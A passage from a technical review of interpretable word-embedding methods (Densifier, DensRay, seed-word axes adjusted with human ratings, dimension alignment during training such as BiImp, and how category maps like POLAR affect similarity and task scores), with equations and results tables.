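α Σ |q · d| − (1 − α) Σ |q · d′|

where d and d′ are, as in DensRay, the differences between words with different labels and with the same label. Since the whole transformation is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, all cosines stay the same. However, only the chosen axis gets a name, and the hundreds of others remain unreadable.

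Densifier improves the matrix by gradient descent. Each step leaves the matrix no longer orthogonal, so the program replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Training is sensitive to the step size, and if the steps are too large, the matrix changes almost at random. Rothe and colleagues start with large steps and shrink them by 1% at each step. The error barely changes at first, then falls steeply within about 50 steps.

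The training labels are only +1 or −1, but every word in the vocabulary gets a graded score. Rothe and colleagues used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well the scores ranked unseen words. In English news vectors, τ was 0.62 for both sentiment and concreteness. It was only 0.36 for word frequency, plausibly because rare words can occur in the same contexts as common ones. On Twitter, the most positive words included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the training list contained no hashtags. *Beyond Labels* (2026) reports that in several embeddings, human ratings changed roughly linearly with an item's distance from a linear classifier's boundary, which helps explain why yes-or-no labels can produce a graded scale.

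DensRay, from Dufter and Schütze, has the same objective with squares in place of the absolute values. Its solution is an eigenvector of the matrix

A = α Σ ddᵀ − α′ Σ d′d′ᵀ

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the best direction. If one axis is not enough, the eigenvector with the next-largest eigenvalue gives the second-best direction, at right angles to the first.

If both word lists have the same length and the two weights are equal, DensRay's best direction is the line from one list's average to the other's. Along any direction q, let the averages of the two lists differ by δ and let their variances be σ₁² and σ₂². The average squared difference is then δ² + σ₁² + σ₂² for words with different labels and σ₁² + σ₂² for words with the same label, counting each word's zero difference from itself. Subtracting the second from the first leaves δ², which is largest along the line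 between the two averages. Averaging the differences between all pairs of positive and negative words gives the same direction. With lists of unequal length, the variances no longer cancel.

In the eight tests on sentiment and concreteness, Densifier's average τ was 0.580, almost the same as DensRay's, so DensRay's main advantage is reliability. Dufter and Schütze trained both methods on 40 random samples of the concreteness list at each of several sizes. At 512 and 2,048 words, at least one Densifier run did much worse than the others. Removing the step that restores orthogonality prevented this failure.

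The simplified formula may also explain why a linear support vector machine did better than either. A difference between averages ignores the correlations between dimensions, which a support vector machine takes into account. For concreteness, Dufter and Schütze split the ratings at the median, which made the lists about equally long. DensRay scored a τ of 0.602 and the support vector machine 0.641. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.602 means that about 80% of word pairs are in the right order.

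Densifier can reserve separate axes for several properties in one rotation, but only if the properties are largely unrelated. Rothe and colleagues assumed this of sentiment, concreteness and frequency, and noted that it may not hold for other properties. DensRay has to find the axes one at a time.

A named axis is also easy to delete. When Dufter and Schütze removed a gender axis, the largest gap between an occupation's similarity to "woman" and to "man" fell from 0.23 to 0.11. After the removal, "lawyer" was still closer to "woman" than to "man", with similarities of 0.27 and 0.16.

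### Correcting directions with human ratings

Lists of a few contrasting words, called seed words, can miss the property they are meant to define. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, start with such lists. For danger, they subtract "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" from "safe", "harmless" and "calm" in all nine combinations and average the results. They then adjust the direction f to fit human ratings y by minimising

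Σᵢ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)²

where c and b convert the ratings to the scale of the embedding. A second term keeps f close to the seed direction. In the full version, the seed words also enter the sum as if people had given them extreme ratings.

The main data set has ratings of objects in nine categories, mostly with 50 objects each, on properties such as size, danger and cost. Erk and Apidianaki trained on four fifths of the objects and checked how often a test word was ranked correctly against another test word or a training word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

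| Information used | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed words | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Human ratings | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ratings and seed direction | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Ratings, seed direction and seed words as rated examples | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The full version improved on the seed words for all 50 combinations of category and property that Erk and Apidianaki had not used to tune the method. Accuracy rose by 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of cases with the worst seed directions and by 1.7 points in the fifth with the best. It rose from 0.46 to 0.78 for the speed of sports and stayed at 0.87 for the gender of first names. Seed words already worked well on two larger sets of over 1,100 words each, one rated for complexity and the other for formality. With GloVe, the full version lowered accuracy on these sets, from 0.74 to 0.72 for complexity and from 0.73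 to 0.69 for formality.

Part of the gain on objects comes from how accuracy is scored. A fitted direction places the training words in nearly the right positions, so when the program compares a test word with a training word, it predicts only one of the two positions. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (Neu, Dillon and Erk, 2025) reports accuracy both with and without these comparisons, using a different set of GloVe vectors. Adding ratings raised accuracy from 0.631 to 0.779 when comparisons with training words counted, but only from 0.629 to 0.701 between test words, which is the better measure of how well the method orders new words.

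Erk and Apidianaki attribute the failure of ratings alone to overfitting. With about 40 training words and 300 coordinates, some direction will fit almost any set of ratings. They confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words, which still gave a perfect fit. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because Neu and colleagues succeeded without seed words. They fit the order of the ratings instead of their values, with the loss

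max(0, m − s_b + s_a)

for a word b that people rated higher than a word a, where s_a and s_b are the predicted scores and m is a margin. This has just as many coordinates to fit, yet it reached 0.703 between test words and 0.797 with training words included. One possible reason is that the earlier loss is also zero when f, c and b are all zero, which fits the ratings perfectly and predicts nothing. The margin rules out this solution.

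Neu and colleagues also show that the most predictive seed words can be a poor match for the name of a dimension. They wanted to predict which verbs allow phrases like "the frozen lake" but not "the played child", and chose seeds that improved the prediction. For agentivity, the degree to which someone acts deliberately, the best seeds were "think", "you", "he", "she" and "causally" at one end and "affected" at the other. Obvious choices such as "intentional" and "agent" did not help. The resulting directions predicted people's judgements of these phrases much better than direct ratings of the verbs did, but they had an advantage because their seeds had been chosen using the same judgements. It is also less clear that an axis with "you" and "she" at one end should be called "agentivity".

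Sociologists use such axes to study culture and have begun to test the word lists that define them more systematically. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes a reliability coefficient based on simulated documents.

### Opposites in large language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the method to the input word vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. They averaged ten antonym pairs for each of 28 scales and compared the positions of 301 words on each scale with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

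Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between dimensions across the vocabulary. Whitening lowered the average correlation with the human ratings by about 20%. They conclude that some of the overlap between scales is part of their meaning, since people also associate "soft" with "kind". POLAR's pseudo-inverse has a similar effect to whitening when there are more pairs than dimensions, because it scales down whatever many of the directions have in common. Simple projection onto each direction might therefore agree better with human ratings, but Mathew and colleagues did not compare the two.

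In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied the middle layers of two Llama models instead of the input vectors. With 32 scales and 360 words, the best correlations exceeded 0.8 and the weakest were above 0.3. Three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. Three components would account for about 9% if the directions were at right angles. A list of 1,468 pairs therefore contains far fewer than 1,468 independent meanings.

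The method also works in more than one language. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a study on controlling a robot's facial expressions, built axes for valence, arousal and dominance from Chinese words in a small Qwen model. The axes' rank correlations with human ratings were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.70, respectively. The test words were grouped by their most salient dimension, which probably made them easier to rank than a random sample.

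### Categories without an opposite

Opposites suit qualities, such as "acute–chronic" or "benign–malignant", but most categories that name a kind of thing, such as "Hormone", "Fungus" or "Metals", have no opposite. The UMLS semantic types "Physiologic Function" and "Pathologic Function" are an exception, as they come close to a pair. Even a scale with clear poles can lack enough words. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped "deserving–undeserving" because they could not find enough antonym pairs for it.

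Mathew and colleagues let experts supply any contrast they find useful, such as "Republican–Democrat". For medical terms, one could contrast "hormone" with "enzyme", but a score near zero would be ambiguous because the word could be related to both terms or to neither. With a separate dimension for each term, a word related to both scores high on both dimensions, and an unrelated word scores low on both.

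*Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (2025) found that directions learned from data are often one-sided too. For example, one direction related to space had "railway", "suburban" and "northwest" at one end. The other end of such directions typically held words unrelated to the theme, so naming it would suggest a contrast that does not exist.

The alternative is to contrast a category's words with the rest of the vocabulary, as the SEMCAT maps do. This removes the common component just as subtracting an antonym does. Park, Choe and colleagues take a related approach in large language models. As *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarizes their work, a pair such as "male–female" corresponds to a direction, whereas a feature without an opposite, such as "is an animal", corresponds to a vector whose length also matters. Several mutually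 exclusive categories form a shape with one corner per category. Four classes of drugs, for example, would be the corners of a tetrahedron, and no class would have to be another's opposite.

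## Aligning dimensions during training instead of afterwards

All the maps described so far start from finished vectors. The main alternative is to change the training itself so that the dimensions have names from the start. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2018) argues for this because earlier ways of making embeddings readable usually lowered their scores on similarity and analogy tests. The paper suggests this may happen because transforming a finished space distorts the structure it acquired in training.

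### The modified GloVe objective

Their method assigns one category to each of 300 dimensions and adds a penalty to GloVe's training objective. Summed over all pairs of words i and j, the program minimises

f(Xᵢⱼ) [ (wᵢ · cⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)² + k ( Σₗ g(wᵢₗ) + Σₗ g(cⱼₗ) ) ]

The squared term is GloVe's usual error, and f gives rare pairs less weight. The first inner sum covers only the dimensions l whose category contains word i, and the second only those whose category contains word j. A word that belongs to no category has no penalty. The function g is

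g(x) = ½ e^(−2x) if x < 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise

where x is the word's value on the assigned dimension. The two pieces meet at 0.5 with the same height and slope. The slope determines how hard training pushes the value up:

| Value x | Penalty g(x) | Upward push |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.36 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The penalty strongly pushes up a category word's value when it is negative and has almost no effect when it is already high. GloVe did not converge properly with the slower curve e^(−x), and much faster curves decayed before the penalty had any effect.

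The weight k balances the two goals. Şenel and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 0.4. Interpretability rose steeply up to 0.1 and stopped rising at about 0.3, because their measure depends on rankings and the category words had already reached the top. Larger weights lowered the scores on syntactic analogies. They chose 0.1, which kept similarity and analogy scores at about GloVe's level and raised the share of correct answers in a word intrusion test from 28% to 71%.

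The penalty has little effect on how well the vectors fit the text because many different sets of vectors fit it equally well. The penalty differs between these sets, so training can reduce it a good deal by choosing among them.

### Cutting 300 categories from Roget's Thesaurus

Roget's Thesaurus arranges English words in a tree, from a few broad classes down to about 1,000 small categories. Şenel and colleagues first removed phrases and obscure words. Their program then walks down the tree level by level and counts the different words below each node:

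1. If there are fewer than 452, all of them become one word group.
2. If there are more, the program discards the node and examines its children.
3. If a node is too large but has no children, the program keeps its 452 most frequent words.

A limit much higher than 452 gives a few large, heavily overlapping groups, and a much lower one gives many tiny groups. With the limit at 452, the program found 566 groups. Removing the 259 smallest, all with fewer than 38 words, and another 7 based on word frequency left 300, one per dimension.

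They describe the remaining groups as covering most concepts in the language, but almost half of the original groups are gone, and the number kept depends on the number of dimensions, not on the language. The words within a group are also only loosely related. The most frequent words under "Arrival" are "land", "home", "light", "airport" and "return", most of which usually have nothing to do with arriving.

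### How other words follow

The groups contain 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary, each in two groups on average, so the penalty acts directly on about 33,000 of some 90 million coordinates. GloVe's own error term aligns the other words. Suppose that "battle" is in the "Warfare" group and has a high value on that dimension. If "mujahideen" often occurs near "battle", the inner product of their vectors has to be large. Each training step changes a word's coordinates in proportion to its neighbour's, so "mujahideen" rises most on the dimensions where "battle" is already high. "Mujahideen", "army" and "soldiers" all scored high on "Warfare" without being in the group.

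The same mechanism also spreads errors. The "Taste" group contains "polish", in the sense of refinement. The vocabulary ignores capital letters, so this word shares a vector with the nationality, and "warsaw", "kraków" and "katarzyna" ended up among the dimension's top words. The archaeological cultures "przeworsk", "cucuteni" and "plaquemine" did too, as did "culture" itself, so a second ambiguity probably contributed. Şenel and colleagues found this dimension while looking for bad ones, and most of the others they inspected were much better.

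### Does the timing matter?

Projecting ordinary GloVe vectors onto the average vector of each of the same 300 groups, after training, produced dimensions just as readable as those from the modified training. The paper's interpretability score measures how fully the best-matching SEMCAT category appears among a dimension's extreme words. The projection scored 65.0, the modified training 65.2 and plain GloVe 29.2. Under a stricter setting that requires at least ten words per category instead of five, the projection scored 54.0 and the modified training 45.9.

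The difference was in the geometry, where the projection reduced the average correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.55 to 0.25 and accuracy on semantic analogies from 79% to 12%. This supports the claim that a later transformation can do serious damage, but the projection was crude. Group averages tend to share a large common component, and the procedure neither removes it nor keeps the 300 directions apart. Replacing the matrix of averages with the nearest orthogonal matrix would have left every cosine unchanged, probably with some loss of readability. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that every later alignment must distort the space.

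Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson (2019), in *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors*, offer a more even comparison for single dimensions. They used a probabilistic embedding model that lets researchers set expectations before training, for example that "man" should be near 1 and "woman" near −1 on a certain dimension. They then trained the same model without such expectations and built the dimension afterwards by subtracting the vectors of antonyms. For both versions, they tested whether held-out words, such as first names, fell on the correct side of zero.

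On three collections of 1.8 to 40 million words, alignment during training was generally as good or better. The exception was gender in speeches from the US Congress, where names such as "Madison" and "Jordan" were on the wrong side of the gender dimension. These names could be classified correctly from the full vectors, so some information about gender was outside that dimension. Hurtado Bodell and colleagues also found that adding example words helped much more when those words could differ on all other dimensions. Otherwise "brother" and "king" get practically the same vector. The penalty in the modified GloVe allows these differences because it affects only a word's assigned dimensions.

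### BiImp: a category at each end

The modified GloVe uses only the positive end of each dimension. *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) gives the negative end its own category, so that 300 dimensions can represent 600 categories. The method, BiImp, works with word2vec's skip-gram model. The two categories on a dimension can be opposites, but in the main experiment the program paired categories at random and drew again if the two shared a word.

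Skip-gram maximises its objective, so BiImp subtracts k·g(x) for words at the positive end. For words at the negative end, the published formula adds k·g(x), which rewards low values. Taken literally, this reward grows without limit as x falls, with a slope of 7.4 at −1 and 55 at −2, whereas the push at the positive end fades as x grows. Subtracting k·g(−x) instead would treat the two ends symmetrically. The two ends got similar scores in the experiments, so the program may use something like this symmetric version.

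Random pairing saves space, but like contrasting "hormone" with "enzyme", it keeps a word related to both categories from scoring high on both. Checking the lists for shared words prevents this only for words on the lists.

The best results came from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense and links each sense to broader and narrower ones. Starting at the top, the program repeatedly splits the largest group into its narrower concepts. The 600 groups average 32 words, compared with 67 for groups from Roget's Thesaurus. WordNet's separate senses help make cleaner lists, but a word with several senses, such as "polish", would still have only one vector.

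Şenel and colleagues trained BiImp on 2.1 billion words of Wikipedia and compared it with other methods. The similarity column gives the average correlation over 13 tests.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Interpretability, positive end | Interpretability, negative end | Semantic analogies (%) | Syntactic analogies (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 300 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 0.61 |
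| Rotation by Park and colleagues | 300 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 0.61 |
| POLAR, same word2vec vectors | 500 | 23.9 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 0.55 |
| POLAR, Google News vectors | 1,465 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 0.60 |
| Modified GloVe | 300 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 80.2 | 63.4 | 0.57 |
| BiImp | 300 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 79.7 | 66.3 | 0.60 |

BiImp clearly scores higher than POLAR on interpretability, but the measure is biased towards BiImp. It is based on SEMCAT's categories, and BiImp's word groups are also categories. A POLAR dimension such as "cold–hot" can be readable without matching any SEMCAT category. Şenel and colleagues conclude that arbitrary pairs of categories are better than opposites, but the comparison can't show this because BiImp also aligns its dimensions during training, while POLAR does so afterwards.

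The BiImp row gives interpretability at a weight of 0.2 and task scores averaged over weights from 0.025 to 0.2. At a weight of 1, interpretability rises to 52.9 and 57.8, but task performance falls. In a version that reserves one of the 300 dimensions for gender, raising the weight from 0.2 to 1 reduced the syntactic analogy score from 65% to 46% and the similarity score from 0.59 to 0.49. Alignment during training can therefore also distort the space if the penalty is strong enough.

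### A dimension for gender

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced GN-GloVe, which reserves one GloVe coordinate for gender. It pushes male and female words apart on that coordinate and discourages gender differences on the others. The average projection of occupations onto the "he–she" direction fell from 0.080 to 0.052. Hard debiasing, which removes the gender direction from neutral words after training, reduced it further, to 0.019. GN-GloVe was better at telling real gender pairs, such as "waiter–waitress", from stereotypes, such as "doctor–nurse". In a test with four word pairs per question, it picked the real gender pair as most like "he–she" 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard debiasing.

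BiImp places male words at one end of a dimension and female words at the other. The resulting scores for occupations correlated more strongly with human ratings of gender stereotypes than scores from the "she–he" direction did. However, according to the paper, the word groups and the ratings both come from the same set of 291 professions, so the test may be partly circular.

A second experiment is more informative. A classifier had to predict people's occupations from 397,907 short biographies, and the fairness measure was the gap between women and men in how often it recognised an occupation correctly:

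| Vectors | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.717 | 0.094 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.700 | 0.105 |
| Strong debiasing (applied to all words) | 0.699 | 0.087 |
| BiImp and strong debiasing | 0.697 | 0.066 |

Combining BiImp with strong debiasing reduced the gap by 30% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Strong debiasing alone lowered accuracy by nearly as much. The table has no row for BiImp without strong debiasing, so BiImp's separate contribution is unknown.

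Even a good gender dimension doesn't contain all the information about gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) trained a classifier on 1,000 words with strong gender associations and tested it on 4,000 others. Using GN-GloVe vectors, it recovered the original association for 96.5% of the test words. They don't state whether they removed the gender coordinate first, which would affect the result. But the figure was still 88.9% after hard debiasing, which leaves neutral words with no projection on the gender direction. Words like "nurse" and "receptionist" remain close to each other even when neither is closer to "she" than to "he". For the same reason, deleting a "Hormone" dimension would not remove all the information about hormones from an embedding.

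### Small, specialised collections

*SEMIE* (Gupta and Rao, 2021) combines both approaches for collections of technical documents, such as complaints about cars, in which every document already belongs to a class. Before training, the program inserts a marker for the class, such as "A_Tires", at random positions in each document, three times in a text of 64 words and five times in one of 1,000. Word2vec then learns vectors for both the markers and the words. After training, the program raises or lowers each word's values according to the markers closest to it in rank on each dimension. Finally, it uses a sparse method to expand the vectors to ten times as many dimensions and names each dimension after its highest-ranked marker.

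Classification accuracy stayed at 87.5% for the car complaints and rose by about one percentage point for news and by less for questions and answers. In word intrusion tests with five choices, where guessing gives 20%, precision on the car complaints rose from 26% to 30% with one sparse method and barely changed with the other. Precision on news fell with both methods.

The names are also unreliable, because each dimension is named after its highest-ranking marker, whether or not that marker fits. The top words of one "Seat Belts" dimension match its name ("webbing, anchorage, limiter, waist, unbuckle"), but those of a "Sports" dimension do not ("abuse, hyperactivity, psychiatric, drank, suffers"). For the car complaints, 1,130 dimensions also have to share ten class names. Even the "small" collections have at least 730,000 documents each, so the study provides little evidence about a hospital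 department with a few thousand reports.

### The cost of retraining

Aligning dimensions during training requires a full training run on the original text or a similar collection. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) notes that GN-GloVe cannot work on pre-trained vectors, and *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) calls training on a large corpus difficult and expensive. POLAR, by contrast, computes its map in seconds.

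Aligning during training also fixes the categories in advance. When the National Library of Medicine merged "Sign" and "Symptom", a map such as the one by Jha and colleagues would have needed only a new W, whereas an aligned embedding would have needed retraining, which would have given every word a new vector. An aligned embedding also has room for only one set of categories, while several maps, such as one for drugs and one for anatomy, can share an embedding. This method makes most sense for someone who has to train vectors anyway, knows which categories matter and needs the similarities to stay intact.

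Developers of large language models face the same choice. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B with labels for more than 33,000 concepts, because they expect such constraints to work best while a model is still forming its representations. On average, its benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

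Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, instead kept a GPT-2 model frozen and trained a small add-on network with one slot for each predefined relation, such as "birth city". With six relations, switching from one slot to another changed the model's answer as intended in 94.8% of cases. They caution that the match between slots and relations comes from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the information. Steerling-8B uses the named concepts in calculating each word it produces.

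## What the transformation does to similarity and task performance

Mapping a pre-trained embedding onto categories does not necessarily damage it. The same category vectors can increase, decrease or preserve the similarity between two words, depending on how the program turns the vectors into axes.

### Two words under three maps

Take two categories with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The words are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. A program can compute their category scores in at least three ways:

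- Projection takes the inner product of the word with each category vector.
- The inverse map looks for the amounts of the two categories that add up to the word, as POLAR does with its pairs of opposites.
- An orthonormal map turns the category vectors away from each other, by 18 degrees each, until they are at right angles. It then takes inner products with the new axes, (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95).

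| Map | Scores of the word (1, 0) | Scores of the word (0, 1) | Cosine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | (1, 0.6) | (0, 0.8) | 0.51 |
| Inverse map | (1, 0) | (−0.75, 1.25) | −0.51 |
| Nearest orthonormal axes | (0.95, 0.32) | (−0.32, 0.95) | 0 |

Both changes occur because the categories overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. The inner product of the two words is the sum of a shared part, along the direction (2, 1) halfway between the categories, and a separating part, along (1, −2), which gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Projection multiplies the shared part by 1.6 and the separating part by 0.4, which gives 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. The inverse map divides by the same numbers, which gives 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Dividing each result by the product of the new vectors' lengths gives cosines of 0.51 and −0.51.

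Projection therefore exaggerates what the categories have in common, while the inverse map exaggerates their differences. The orthonormal axes avoid both distortions but no longer coincide with the categories, so each category vector scores 0.95 on its own axis and 0.32 on the other.

### The rule for any linear map

With two words written as columns x and y, the inner product of their scores is xᵀWWᵀy, so the cosine in the category space is

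xᵀWWᵀy / √(xᵀWWᵀx · yᵀWWᵀy)

The effect of a map W on similarity depends only on WWᵀ. If this matrix is the identity or a multiple of it, all cosines stay the same. Otherwise, some directions gain weight relative to others. Each column of W corresponds to a category, and doubling the column's length quadruples that category's contribution to every inner product. The SEMCAT map also changes cosines because its matrix is not orthogonal, as Dufter and Schütze point out.

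Two maps with the same WWᵀ produce identical similarities, even if their dimensions have different names. Shuffling the names of all 133 medical categories would leave every similarity score unchanged. Similarity tests can therefore measure how well a map preserves the geometry, but they can't show whether its labels are right.

In *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018) studied a family of maps that includes close relatives of all three. They find the main directions of the whole vocabulary and compute λ for each, the sum of all words' squared values along that direction. The map then multiplies each word's value along the direction by λ^α. With α = 0 nothing changes. With α = 0.5 each direction's contribution to the inner product is multiplied by λ, as it would be after projection onto a large, representative sample of words.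 With α = −0.5 the contribution is divided by λ, which makes all directions equally strong. In the example above, the two categories take the place of the vocabulary, and the two directions have λ = 1.6 and λ = 0.4.

### Fewer categories than dimensions

A map to fewer categories than dimensions also discards part of every vector. Suppose W has 133 orthonormal columns in a 300-dimensional space. If a word's vector points in a random direction, an average of 1/300 of its squared length lies along each column, so the map keeps an average of 133/300, or 44%, of the squared length. For most random vectors, the share is between 36% and 52%.

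Shortening every word vector by the same proportion does no harm, because the cosine ignores length. The transformation does harm when it removes differences between words. For example, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28, but without the third coordinate they are identical and their cosine is 1.

With randomly placed axes, such extreme cases are rare. The cosine of two words with vectors at right angles would typically move by about 0.06 in either direction. Unlike random axes, expert categories probably lie along directions in which medical terms vary a lot, so the medical map should keep more than 44% of a typical term, but it loses any information that no category covers.

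Recent text embeddings have a good deal of redundancy. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted random dimensions from six embedding models and measured performance on 26 tasks. Removing up to half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%.

A much larger reduction to expert categories also preserved task performance in one test. In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) mapped BERT's 768 dimensions onto 65 features, such as "Taste" and "Sound", on which people had rated 535 words. They then ranked 37 words by how much their meaning had changed between the 19th century and recent decades, using the average cosine distance between old and new occurrences. The correlation with human judgements was 0.645 in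 the BERT space and 0.644 or 0.667 after a linear map, depending on the text used to fit it. (A final step squeezed the linear scores into the range of the ratings.) Replacing the linear map with a neural network with four hidden layers lowered the correlation to 0.587 or 0.442 and made the predicted ratings of unseen words less accurate.

With 37 words, a correlation of 0.645 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.81, so the small gain is weak evidence of improvement. Averaging over many occurrences also hides errors in individual vectors.

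### The medical map

Jha and colleagues checked their map with two sets of medical concept pairs that people had rated for similarity. One set has 30 pairs, rated separately by physicians and other experts, and the other has 36.

| Vectors | MeSH-1, physicians | MeSH-1, experts | MeSH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 0.817 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| GloVe | 0.806 | 0.754 | 0.759 |
| Category space | 0.802 | 0.743 | 0.779 |

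Compared with CBOW, the correlation fell by about 0.02 on MeSH-1 and rose by 0.01 on MeSH-2. Both changes are tiny for tests of this size. With 30 pairs, increasing one pair's rank error from 5 places to 10 would lower the correlation by about as much as it fell in the physicians' column. The 95% interval around 0.802 runs from about 0.61 to 0.90. The difference is more reliable than this wide interval suggests because the same pairs were used before and after the transformation, but a moderate loss could still go unnoticed.

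Jha and colleagues credit the orthogonality penalty with preserving the similarities, and they suggest that the gain on MeSH-2 comes from removing information unrelated to the categories. They do not report results without the penalty or for 133 random orthonormal axes, so neither explanation has a control. Random axes might do nearly as well. If the cosines of the test pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, random shifts of about 0.06 would lower a correlation of 0.82 only to about 0.78, well within the interval. The result is compatible with a good map, but it is weak evidence that the expert categories or the penalty produced it.

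### POLAR's gains and losses

Mathew and colleagues tested POLAR much more broadly, on word2vec vectors trained on Google News and GloVe vectors trained on web pages. With all the antonym pairs, the accuracies were:

| Task | Decision based on | word2vec | With POLAR | GloVe | With POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: baseball or hockey | classifier | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| News: atheism or Christianity | classifier | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
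| News: IBM or Mac | classifier | 0.737 | 0.717 | 0.804 | 0.802 |
| Noun phrase bracketing | classifier | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.757 |
| Type of question | classifier | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Film reviews | classifier | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Discriminative attributes | cosine | 0.639 | 0.628 | 0.633 | 0.638 |
| Word analogies | cosine | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |

In noun phrase bracketing, the program decides whether "blood pressure medicine" is medicine for blood pressure or "pressure medicine" for blood. In the attributes task, it decides whether a word such as "red" distinguishes an apple from a banana.

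The classifier scores show no clear trend. Across the twelve comparisons, five scores rose, six fell and one stayed the same. Some of the changes are very small. On question types, the classifier labelled two more of the 500 questions correctly with word2vec and one more with GloVe. The largest gain was 27 of 717 articles on the religion task with word2vec, but the score on that task fell with GloVe. Analogy scores fell with both embeddings.

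The word similarity tests show a sharper split between the two embeddings:

| Test | word2vec | With POLAR | GloVe | With POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.455 |
| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.772 | 0.758 | 0.695 | 0.777 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| WordSim-353, all pairs | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.646 | 0.733 |
| Miller–Charles | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.869 |
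| Rubenstein–Goodenough | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| MEN | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.736 | 0.783 |
| Rare words | 0.534 | 0.484 | 0.384 | 0.451 |
| MT-771 | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.684 | 0.678 |

GloVe improved on seven of the nine tests, while word2vec got worse on eight. Mathew and colleagues conclude that POLAR adds interpretability without compromising performance. That is fair for the classifiers, but word2vec's relatedness score fell from 0.635 to 0.554, a real loss for anyone who relies on cosine similarities between its vectors.

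The similarity rule suggests a reason for the split. POLAR's matrix is W = D⁺, where the rows of D are the differences between opposites. With more pairs than dimensions,

WWᵀ = (DᵀD)⁻¹

DᵀD is the scatter of the antonym directions, which is large along any axis where many antonym pairs differ strongly. POLAR divides by it. Suppose the scatter is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The words (3, 1) and (3, −1) originally have a cosine of 0.8 because both are high on the first axis. POLAR gives that axis a ninth of its former weight, so the cosine falls to (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. If the scatter were equal in all directions, the cosines would not change.

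If POLAR used random word pairs instead of antonyms, their differences would vary most in the directions where the words themselves vary most, and POLAR would amount to whitening without first subtracting the average vector. Real antonym pairs probably share some of this pattern. An embedding dominated by a few strong directions should then benefit more than one that is already fairly even. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) measured evenness on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that GloVe is much less even than word2vec, at 0.065 compared with 0.7. Removing the average vector and the two strongest directions from GloVe raised its score on SimLex-999 from 0.408 to 0.450 and on rare words from 0.464 to 0.520. It also lowered the score on Rubenstein–Goodenough, one of the two tests on which POLAR lowered GloVe's score. The corresponding change to word2vec brought only small gains.

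Whitening itself gives results closer to POLAR's. In *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024), it raised GloVe's score on a sentence similarity test from 46.2 to 52.2 and lowered word2vec's from 57.0 to 56.0. When Yokoi and colleagues weighted each word by its frequency, both scores rose to almost 67. Which words determine the scatter can therefore matter more than the whitening, which suggests that POLAR's scores also depend on the antonym list.

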